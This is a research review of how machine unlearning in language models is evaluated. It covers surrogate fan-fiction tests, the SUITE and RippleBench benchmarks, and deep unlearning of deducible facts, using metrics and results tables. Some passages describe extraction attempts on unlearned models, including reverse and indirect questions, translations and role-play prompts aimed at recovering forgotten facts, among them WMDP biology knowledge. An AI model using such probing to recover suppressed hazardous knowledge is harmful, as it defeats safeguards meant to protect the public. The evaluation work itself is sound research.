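They start from the premise that unlearning has no natural held-out set, and they reject two substitutes as impractical. Comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set costs too much. Writing questions about the forget set, as MUSE does, would mean covering everything a model could infer from the text, which they think is as hard as unlearning itself. They instead propose a surrogate dataset of sentences that are not in the forget set but reflect what a model learns from it. If a metric (a score for forgetting) indicates success on the forget set but failure on the surrogates, a developer who wants the knowledge gone can't rely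 on the forget-set result.

### Twelve novels and their fan fiction

Their first surrogate was fan fiction, stories that readers write using the characters and setting of a published work. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel, which they call Book X, with the other 11 as the retain set. Book X came out after the cutoff for Llama 3's pretraining data, so the model could not have been pretrained on it. They avoided Harry Potter because it appears so widely in English text that it may not be typical of copyrighted books.

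For each sentence of the Book X fan fiction, they averaged the model's last-layer activations and measured the distance to the 100 nearest sentences of Book X. They also computed Min-K%, a score designed to detect whether a sentence was in the training data. The score is based on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, since even those should be fairly probable in a sentence the model was trained on. A low score after unlearning counts as forgetting.

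Sentences farther from the novel scored as less forgotten. Jia and colleagues had expected a reliable metric to show no such relationship, because fan fiction builds on the novel even when its sentences look different. They conclude that the metric depends too heavily on a sentence's position in the model's internal representation.

A simpler explanation is that the fan fiction was itself training data, making up about 47 of the 82 megabytes of fine-tuning text. The model had learned those sentences directly, and the unlearning ran only on Book X. Min-K% is supposed to give training data a high score, so a high score on fan fiction is correct. The unlearning probably also lowered the probability of sentences close to the novel, with a weaker effect on those further from it. To test whether the model kept knowledge derived from the novel, the researchers would have had to leave the fan fiction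 out of the fine-tuning.

### Generating surrogate sentences

Most forget sets have no fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues developed a procedure, Proximal Surrogate Generation, that can make surrogates for any forget set. Under this procedure, a sentence counts as derived from the forget set if training a model on the forget set makes the sentence more probable.

1. The researchers take the model as it was before unlearning and fine-tune a copy of it on the forget set alone.
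2. The original model continues a sentence from the forget set, which gives a first draft.
3. They rewrite the draft over several rounds. In each round, an automatic search changes the text to move its internal representation away from the forget set. The model then rephrases the result in natural language, with a preference for words that the fine-tuned copy finds probable.
4. They keep the final sentence only if it passes three filters.

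The filters' thresholds are based on the forget set. A sentence counts as learned from the forget set if the extra training raised its probability more than it did for the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences. It counts as distant if its average distance to its 100 nearest forget-set sentences is more than 1.5 times what is typical within the forget set. The fluency filter removes gibberish by requiring a sentence to be more probable under the original model than the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences.

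A surrogate set can be as small as 100 sentences. The procedure selects sentences without using the unlearned model, so its choices don't depend on which sentences a method failed to forget.

The first filter doesn't guarantee, as Jia and colleagues say it does, that the surrogates contain knowledge learned from the forget set, because fine-tuning on any fantasy novel would make sentences about swords and castles more probable. They checked this by sorting the surrogates by topic. A method based on word use placed 87% of the surrogates for Book X in the novel's five largest topics. A second method, based on a language model's representations, placed 63% outside every topic in the novel. But when the researchers ran it on Book X and the retained novels together, 90% of the surrogates fell into topics made up mostly of Book X sentences. This is decent evidence that the surrogates resemble Book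 X more than they resemble other fantasy novels, but it doesn't show that any of them states something that happens in the book.

### Eighteen unlearned models

The main experiment used three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) and three forget sets: Book X, the WMDP biology corpus, and the toxic part of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The researchers unlearned each forget set from each model with NPO and with RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. Before unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on the novels or the comments, but not on the biology corpus, which they assumed was already in the pretraining data.

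They then scored 100 surrogates and 100 random forget-set sentences on each unlearned model with seven metrics, repeating the random draw 100 times. On every metric, a higher score means that a sentence looks less forgotten. They compared the two groups with the standardized mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score of surrogates} - \text{mean score of forget-set sentences}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

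They call a metric inconsistent if $d$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.5 means a random surrogate looks less forgotten than a random forget-set sentence about 64% of the time. For Min-K% on Book X, with Llama and NPO, $d$ was 2.16, which corresponds to about 94%.

The metrics were inconsistent in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). The surrogates looked less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in the other nine, so 54% of all comparisons support the claim that forgetting is overestimated. The table shows how many of the six comparisons for each metric and forget set were inconsistent.

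| Metric | What it measures | Book X | Toxic comments | WMDP biology | Total of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the model finds the sentence | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| zlib ratio | Likelihood relative to how far the text can be compressed | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least expected words | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K%, adjusted for the probabilities of the alternative words | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
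| Memorization | How much of the sentence an optimised prompt can extract | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Orthogonalization | Likelihood after partly reversing the unlearning | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Logit lens | Likelihood according to an earlier layer | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| All metrics | | 38 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 77 of 126 |

The result is strong for the novel and much weaker elsewhere. On Zephyr, only two of the 14 comparisons for toxic comments were inconsistent, and in both the surrogates looked more forgotten. The inconsistency was more common with RMU (43 of 63) than with NPO (34 of 63), even though RMU's effect spread widely on the WMDP exam. RMU works on activations, and the procedure picks sentences whose activations are unusual for the forget set, so these sentences may not trigger RMU's effect.

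Eight of the nine comparisons in the opposite direction come from the zlib ratio, including all six on biology. That score depends on how repetitive a text is, regardless of what the model knows, so it may reflect a difference between research papers and machine-written sentences. Orthogonalization gives inconsistent results on biology, where $d$ ranges from −4.10 to 3.44.

Jia and colleagues repeated the NPO run on Llama and Book X with four random seeds and found the same gap each time. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, the gap appeared for most metrics but not for orthogonalization or the logit lens. Those two metrics barely distinguished Book X from the retained novels, which suggests that the unlearning had not worked well.

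The 126 comparisons are not independent. The nine pairs of model and forget set each have one surrogate set, which is used for both NPO and RMU, and most of the metrics are calculated from the probabilities the model gives to a sentence's words. With 100 sentences in each group, a $d$ of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.28, so many of the comparisons near the threshold could have fallen on the other side.

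### Boundary cases and ordinary questions

The 61.1% is best read as the success rate of a deliberate attempt to falsify metrics, not as an estimate of how often ordinary held-out questions would disagree with a test on the forget set. Jia and colleagues say that they want to falsify metrics, for which one counterexample is enough. They deliberately choose surrogates far from the forget set and call them "boundary cases". The result also depends on the distance they require. On Llama, when they lowered the threshold from 1.5 times the typical distance to the typical distance itself, most differences fell below 1 and some were close to zero. The differences grew as they raised the threshold towards 2.

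They also score only the unlearned model, so the differences can't be converted into removal scores. Suppose that on some metric the surrogates average 0.6 before unlearning and the novel 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that unlearning lowers both averages by 0.2. Despite the equal drop, $d$ is still 1 and the metric counts as inconsistent. The surrogates could plausibly start with higher scores because a model wrote them, and models tend to predict their own prose well.

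A retrained reference model would show how probable the surrogates are for a model that was never trained on Book X. Jia and colleagues rule out retraining because it takes too much compute, but for Llama and Book X it would only mean repeating the fine-tuning without that novel, much as TOFU and MUSE do.

To build *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) identified the topic of each question in the WMDP biology exam, retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic and had a language model write five four-choice questions from each article. This gave 352,961 questions at graded distances from the target, none of them selected as boundary cases. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target and less farther away.

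This agrees with the fan-fiction result that forgetting fades with distance, but in Rinberg and colleagues' data the subject also changes with distance. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses, those a few hundred places down the list cover herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and the most distant include one on a cyberattack on the British Library. A developer would want forgetting to fade over that range. Jia and colleagues make the more specific claim that forgetting also fades for text that is distant in form but still derives from the target. The Wikipedia questions don't separate that effect from fading due to a change of subject.

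Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much better on questions about the closest articles than on the WMDP exam itself. They infer that the methods suppress particular wordings rather than concepts. But some of the gap probably exists because the article questions are easier. Crowd workers who had not seen the underlying facts answered 48% of an easier subset correctly, so general knowledge helps a lot. The right answer is also option B or C 82% of the time, so a model that had lost the knowledge but guessed between those two would score about 41%.

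### Whether fan fiction ought to be forgotten

Jia and colleagues say that whether to test on surrogates depends on why somebody wants the unlearning. For data-level unlearning, such as removing personal information, they see no reason to do so. For knowledge-level unlearning, which they associate with copyright and safety, they argue that a model that has unlearned a novel should do worse on fan fiction about it.

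Lee and colleagues instead put articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki in MUSE's retain set, as knowledge of the subject that should survive the unlearning of the novels. Yet a wiki article that summarises the plot derives from the novels at least as directly as fan fiction does. A model that forgot the plot along with the text could therefore pass a test that treats derived text as material to forget, but fail MUSE's test of retained knowledge.

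Copyright law supports testing on more than a book's original sentences, but it gives no general reason to make a model forget everything it learned from the book. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, explain that infringement in the European Union can extend beyond literal copying to plot, characters and narrative voice. However, the law also has exceptions for parody and pastiche, which might cover some fan fiction, and it protects an author's expression rather than the underlying ideas.

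Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature and had a language model judge how closely the models' output resembled the originals. Unlearning with NPO reduced the resemblance substantially but left detectable traces of style. The instruction-tuned models already showed some resemblance before fine-tuning, so part of the remaining resemblance may not have come from the books.

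Even if unlearning a novel should also remove fan fiction based on it, the metrics may not be at fault when the fan fiction remains. A method may have suppressed only the novel's own sentences, in which case a low score on the novel and a high score on the surrogates are both accurate. Jia and colleagues accept that this could explain their results, but argue that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst case over the forget set and related text. That is reasonable, but it mostly calls for better test material, since the existing metrics showed the difference once they were applied to the surrogates.

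A developer who has unlearned knowledge of biological weapons might be unable to publish the forget set and could report results on related text instead. Jia and colleagues warn that such a developer could mislead readers by picking the text that looks best forgotten. The nine comparisons in which the surrogates scored lower than the forget set suggest that such text would sometimes be easy to find.

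Jia and colleagues advise against adding the surrogates to the forget set, because that would be like training on the validation data. For knowledge-level goals, they recommend an external test set and groups of examples that all depend on the same piece of knowledge, but they leave open what a good test set would contain. A small difference between the surrogates and the forget set does not prove that a metric is sound, because other surrogates might still reveal flaws in it. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to evaluate knowledge-level unlearning faithfully, in which case unlearning may be the wrong tool for copyright and safety.

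## The SUITE benchmark: unseen questions about the same real events

Jia and colleagues had to argue that a model that has unlearned a novel should also forget fan fiction based on it. A benchmark can avoid that dispute if every test question asks for a fact in the forget set and only the way of asking changes. Peleg and colleagues published such a benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), in July 2026. Its facts come from real events that the models read about in pretraining, so it has no retrained reference model, unlike TOFU and MUSE.

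### Twenty-five facts and three ways to ask

SUITE has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's 13-year conservatorship, during which other people controlled her affairs. The last two require a model to forget one sensitive episode in a person's life but keep the rest of what it knows about them.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 25 facts for each topic, five general and 20 specific, and checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. They told Gemini to put one detail in each fact and to avoid questions with only two possible answers, such as which of the two boosters failed. Gemini also had to avoid descriptions that fit more than one event, such as "the mission carrying seven crew members", because the shuttle Columbia also had a crew of seven when it was lost.

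Each fact appears in three kinds of question: direct (how long after liftoff did Challenger break apart?), reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?) and indirect (how far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?). Training uses only direct and reverse questions, so the indirect ones test an unseen form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of every training question. Gemini wrote the test versions so that a method can't pass by adapting to one writer's style.

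A fact counts as forgotten only if no test question about it gets the model to reveal the answer, as judged by another language model. The evaluator asks every version of each question with and without example questions in front, about 90 prompts per fact. This rule is stricter than averaging over the prompts. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of revealing the fact, at least one of the 90 would reveal it about 60% of the time. The real effect is smaller because rewordings of one question are far from independent, but adding a question can raise the share of facts that count as known and never lower it. The rule also matters before unlearning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the main test model, revealed 71% of the facts in the four topics when asked directly and 95% when any question counted.

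The rule suits a developer who needs to know that nothing leaks, but its scores are not comparable with average accuracy on other benchmarks. The scores are also coarse, because each topic has 25 facts and each fact is worth four points. A score of 12% means three facts, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%.

### Training on direct questions only

Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with an imitation of LKF, an earlier dataset on lesser-known historical facts that two of them had helped to create. They built the imitation from SUITE's material on the Challenger disaster, with direct questions to forget and questions about other space missions and accidents to retain. In the original LKF, 18 of the 20 forget questions on the disaster contain the word "Challenger".

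The table shows the share of the 25 facts that Llama still revealed after unlearning on this imitation. The first column uses reworded versions of the direct questions, as LKF's own test does. PDU optimises for unlearning subject to a limit on the damage to retained knowledge. JensUn, an earlier method from the same group, trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++ is the paper's new method.

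| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Every method seems to have worked on the direct questions, where RMU left one of the 25 facts recoverable and NPO left four. When a fact counted as recoverable if any question brought it out, RMU left all 25 and NPO 24, while gradient difference left four. Testing on paraphrases would not have exposed this failure, because the direct test already used new paraphrases written by a different model. The strictness of the rule doesn't explain the failure either, because the reverse questions alone brought out 92% to 100% of the facts for three of the methods.

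However, the reverse scores overstate how much survived. Every reverse question about the disaster has the same answer, so a model could answer all 25 from one surviving association between a shuttle that broke apart and the name Challenger. It might have lost the 73-second figure and still give the right name. The original model also scored higher on the reverse questions. The indirect questions are better evidence because each has its own answer, and RMU's score on them rose from one fact to 20.

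RMU's failure fits other studies' findings that it is sensitive to vocabulary. Peleg and colleagues gave the models ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American company makes the car of that name. The RMU model produced gibberish every time. When the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible but often wrong answers. Reverse and indirect questions leave out the word that triggers the gibberish. WMDP exam questions usually contain such trigger words, which may be why RMU did so well there and so badly here.

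### What better training data changed

Next, the researchers unlearned the same 25 facts with SUITE's training data. This data adds the reverse questions to the forget set and widens the retain set to include other facts about the shuttle, questions on the same template (such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) and other things named Challenger, such as Challenger Deep in the Pacific. The table shows how results on SUITE's test changed when SUITE data replaced the imitation LKF data.

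| Method | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 12% → 4% | 8% → 0% | 16% → 4% |
| NPO | 28% → 12% | 92% → 0% | 96% → 12% |
| PDU | 24% → 20% | 92% → 24% | 92% → 36% |
| RMU | 80% → 68% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| JensUn | 0% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 12% → 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 4% → 0% |

NPO's fall from 24 facts to three is too large to be noise, and the method was the same in both runs, so most of the improvement came from the data. But most of the fall was on reverse questions, which NPO had now trained on. On direct and indirect questions together, NPO went from seven facts to three, and PDU only from six to five. The improvement on the unseen form is therefore modest. SUITE's data helped mainly because it contained one of the forms in the test.

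RMU failed with both datasets, which suggests that the method is at fault. The researchers also tried RMU at much higher strengths. At the highest strength, accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.0% to 23.5%, about chance level, and the model still revealed 76% of the facts. With the other methods, the model revealed between zero and nine facts after training on identical data, so the choice of method matters as well. Peleg and colleagues conclude that good training data matters at least as much as a good method. That is fair for NPO and PDU on this topic, but RMU failed with all the data they tried.

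Two features of the comparison favour the SUITE data. First, the researchers apparently chose the settings for the LKF-style runs using LKF's own scores, but chose those for the SUITE runs using SUITE's test questions, including the indirect ones. Second, the SUITE data changes several things at once. The researchers removed parts of the retain set one at a time and found no effect on forgetting, but they did this only for JensUn++, which had nothing left to forget. They don't report a run without the reverse questions.

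In the SUITE runs, the researchers matched each forget question with a retain question of similar form. When they removed this pairing, the share of facts known rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 12% to 28% for NPO.

JensUn++ did best almost everywhere, as expected, since its designers developed and tuned it alongside the benchmark. It trains the model to say "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information", and in half of the training cases it first gives the model the beginning of the correct answer, so that the model learns to break off and refuse. Without that step, the model's loss on the training questions fell below one millionth, which would suggest complete success, but the model still revealed 48% of the facts in the test.

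### Three models and four topics

The paper then applies the five best methods, leaving out RMU, to three models and all four topics, unlearning the topics either one after another or all at once. The researchers had tuned the settings on Challenger alone, so the other topics are a cleaner test. The table shows the share of the 100 facts that at least one question revealed, so each fact is worth one percentage point.

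| Method | Llama 3B, in turn | Llama 3B, together | Ministral 3B, in turn | Ministral 3B, together | Qwen 9B, in turn | Qwen 9B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 38% | 6% | 36% | 61% | 53% |
| NPO | 29% | 35% | 36% | 62% | 5% | 43% |
| PDU | 33% | 62% | 15% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| JensUn | 14% | 8% | 4% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
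| JensUn++ | 3% | 8% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 10% |

NPO's score ranges from 5% to 62%, so its 12% on Challenger is a poor predictor of its scores elsewhere. Some of the best scores come from damaged models. When Qwen unlearned the topics one after another, NPO and PDU removed almost all the facts, but accuracy on the retain questions fell from 52% to about 30%. After unlearning with JensUn, between 73% and 92% of the answers to the forget questions were gibberish, which counts as forgetting under the rule.

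Results varied as much between topics as between models. After all four topics were unlearned together from Llama, the NPO model still answered 92% of the reverse questions on Salem, 12% of those on Challenger and none on the other two. The gradient difference model answered 92% on Salem and none on the rest. One would expect such all-or-nothing results if the 25 reverse questions on a topic mostly measure whether the model will still produce one name. Salem accounts for about two-thirds of NPO's 35%.

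The researchers also attacked the models with ten altered versions of the direct questions, including French and Spanish translations, scrambled words and role-play. These raised scores by at most two points when the topics were unlearned one after another and at most five when they were unlearned together. Reverse and indirect questions, which ask plainly for the same fact from another direction, generally brought out more, so an evaluator with limited time would have learned more from them than from these jailbreaks.

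Low scores did not always mean that the information was gone. Peleg and colleagues trained the models further on the retain questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts. For JensUn++, the share of facts revealed rose from 8% to 11% on Llama, from 10% to 12% on Qwen, and from zero to 23% on Ministral. The facts that Ministral revealed must have survived in its weights, since the retain questions could not have taught them.

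Unlearning also affected facts that the models should have kept. Before unlearning, Llama correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with its loss, such as the year of its first flight. After unlearning on the imitation LKF data, four of the six methods scored zero on these questions, and the other two scored 12% and 16%. Llama kept more related facts when the unlearning used SUITE's data. Its average score on such closely related questions, across the three topics that have them, was 44% before unlearning. After the topics were unlearned in turn, it was 39% with JensUn++ and 17% to 31% with the other methods. Ministral had a perfect forgetting score, but its average on the related questions fell from 39% to 23%.

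### Facts that follow from other facts

SUITE's forget set lists the facts to remove, but a model may be able to reconstruct a removed fact from facts outside the set. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat this problem formally. In its example, a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who extracts those two facts can infer the one that was unlearned.

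They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knew and $U$ the set that unlearning removed. Let $R$ be a set of logical rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

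$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

One of the rules is that if B's mother is A, then A's child is B. The reverse question is therefore the simplest case of deduction, with a single premise.

There are usually several ways to block a deduction. For example, forgetting either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father breaks the chain above. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every route to the target, and from which no fact can be left out. Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on whichever set it covered best. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

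The test uses 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts and then unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other loss. Preventing the models from deducing the target from other facts was much harder, because it can require removing more than ten facts. At a recall of at least 80%, the highest accuracy any method reached on any model was 77%, with gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. In a dataset of 700 facts, that means losing about 160 unrelated facts to forget one. Accuracy fell more on family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs.

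Even these figures overstate the methods' success. By the definition of a minimal set, the target can still be deduced whenever recall is below 100%. If the set has five facts and the method removes four, recall is 80% and the target is still deducible. Removing all five would have side effects at least as large as those reported. However, the test checks which facts the model retains and then applies the rules itself, so it doesn't show that the model would draw the conclusion if asked.

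### Searching for the supporting facts

Wu and colleagues knew every fact and rule in advance, but the developer of a pretrained model doesn't. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (September 2026) use the model itself to find the facts that support a target. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley have the same parents supports the fact that they are siblings. The method, DUMIC, works in three steps.

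1. Starting from Ron, it asks the model for related facts and collects the people and things mentioned. A tool that reads words out of the model's middle layers adds candidates that the answer left out. The method checks each link with the model and continues outward until it reaches Ginny or a length limit.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the facts along each path really imply the target. Multiple-choice questions then check that the model knows each fact.
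3. It chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

An ordinary unlearning method then runs on the target and the chosen facts together.

The researchers unlearned 100 facts about Harry Potter from each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They tested the models against a separate map of the novels' facts that GPT-5 and Gemini had built from the text. A path through the map scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise scores the proportional drop in the model's confidence on the path's weakest fact. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. "Nearby answers" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

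| Facts unlearned | Qwen, path score | Qwen, nearby answers | Gemma, path score | Gemma, nearby answers | Gemma, reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Targets only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 70.7% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and the chosen facts | 0.93 | 74.5% | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Removing every supporting fact ruined Gemma. Removing the smaller selection avoided that and still broke more paths than unlearning the targets alone. The gain is less impressive on Qwen, where unlearning the targets alone already scored 0.80. The selection raised this to 0.93 but lost 14 points on nearby answers.

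The starting score on Qwen is high even though that run did not aim at the supporting facts. One wrong answer breaks a whole path, so mild damage to many facts breaks most paths. The targets may also support one another, because the researchers picked the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, and in a novel about a few families, one target could easily be a step on a path to another.

The score measures the supporting facts and does not directly test whether the model can still infer the target. DUMIC trains on supporting facts, so some improvement is built in. The independent map guards against the simplest form of this bias, because the search does not use it. The search found usable paths for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, while the map contained paths for all of them. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 paths and the map yielded 2,794. The method does not address paths that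 the search misses. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the path score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to poorer coverage of the added targets.

### Whether a deducible fact counts as remembered

SUITE's indirect questions and the Weasley example both involve several steps of reasoning, but they test different things. To answer the question about the disaster of January 1986, a model has to identify the event and then recall the figure of 73 seconds. No other fact implies that number, so a model that gives it must have stored it. But a model could work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from what it has read about their parents, even if it has never read a sentence calling them siblings. A correct answer to that question is therefore not evidence that the model remembers such a sentence.

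Under data-level unlearning, the unlearned model should be free to make the deduction because the retrained reference model would make it too. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) defines success similarly for single facts. After unlearning, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model trained on everything except that fact. The paper also treats refusal as a sign of success, on the grounds that a well-behaved model declines when it doesn't know. These two standards agree for an isolated fact but conflict for a deducible one, because the comparison model would be fairly sure of the answer and have no reason to refuse. For deducible facts, training the model to refuse, as JensUn++ does, or to treat every option as equally likely, as Sun and colleagues do, would suppress more than the first standard calls for.

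In knowledge-level unlearning, where an answer comes from matters less than whether someone can get it. If the secret is who a person's child is, a model that names the person's husband and the child's father has revealed it, even if it refuses the direct question and the user has to combine the two facts. Deep unlearning is the right standard for a developer with this goal, but it requires deleting other facts too, and logic alone doesn't determine which ones. Deleting either Ron's or Ginny's link to their parents would work, and DUMIC deletes the one the model is less sure of. In the Flores family, that choice would determine whether the model forgets the marriage or who the child's father is, though nobody had asked to remove either fact.

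An evaluator can use invented data to test whether the fact itself survived unlearning or the model's answers come from deduction. With Wu and colleagues' families, this would require fine-tuning one more copy of the model on every fact except the target. If that copy names Camila's child as often as the unlearned model does, the unlearned model's answers come from deduction. The developer then has to remove more only if the fact must also be impossible to deduce.
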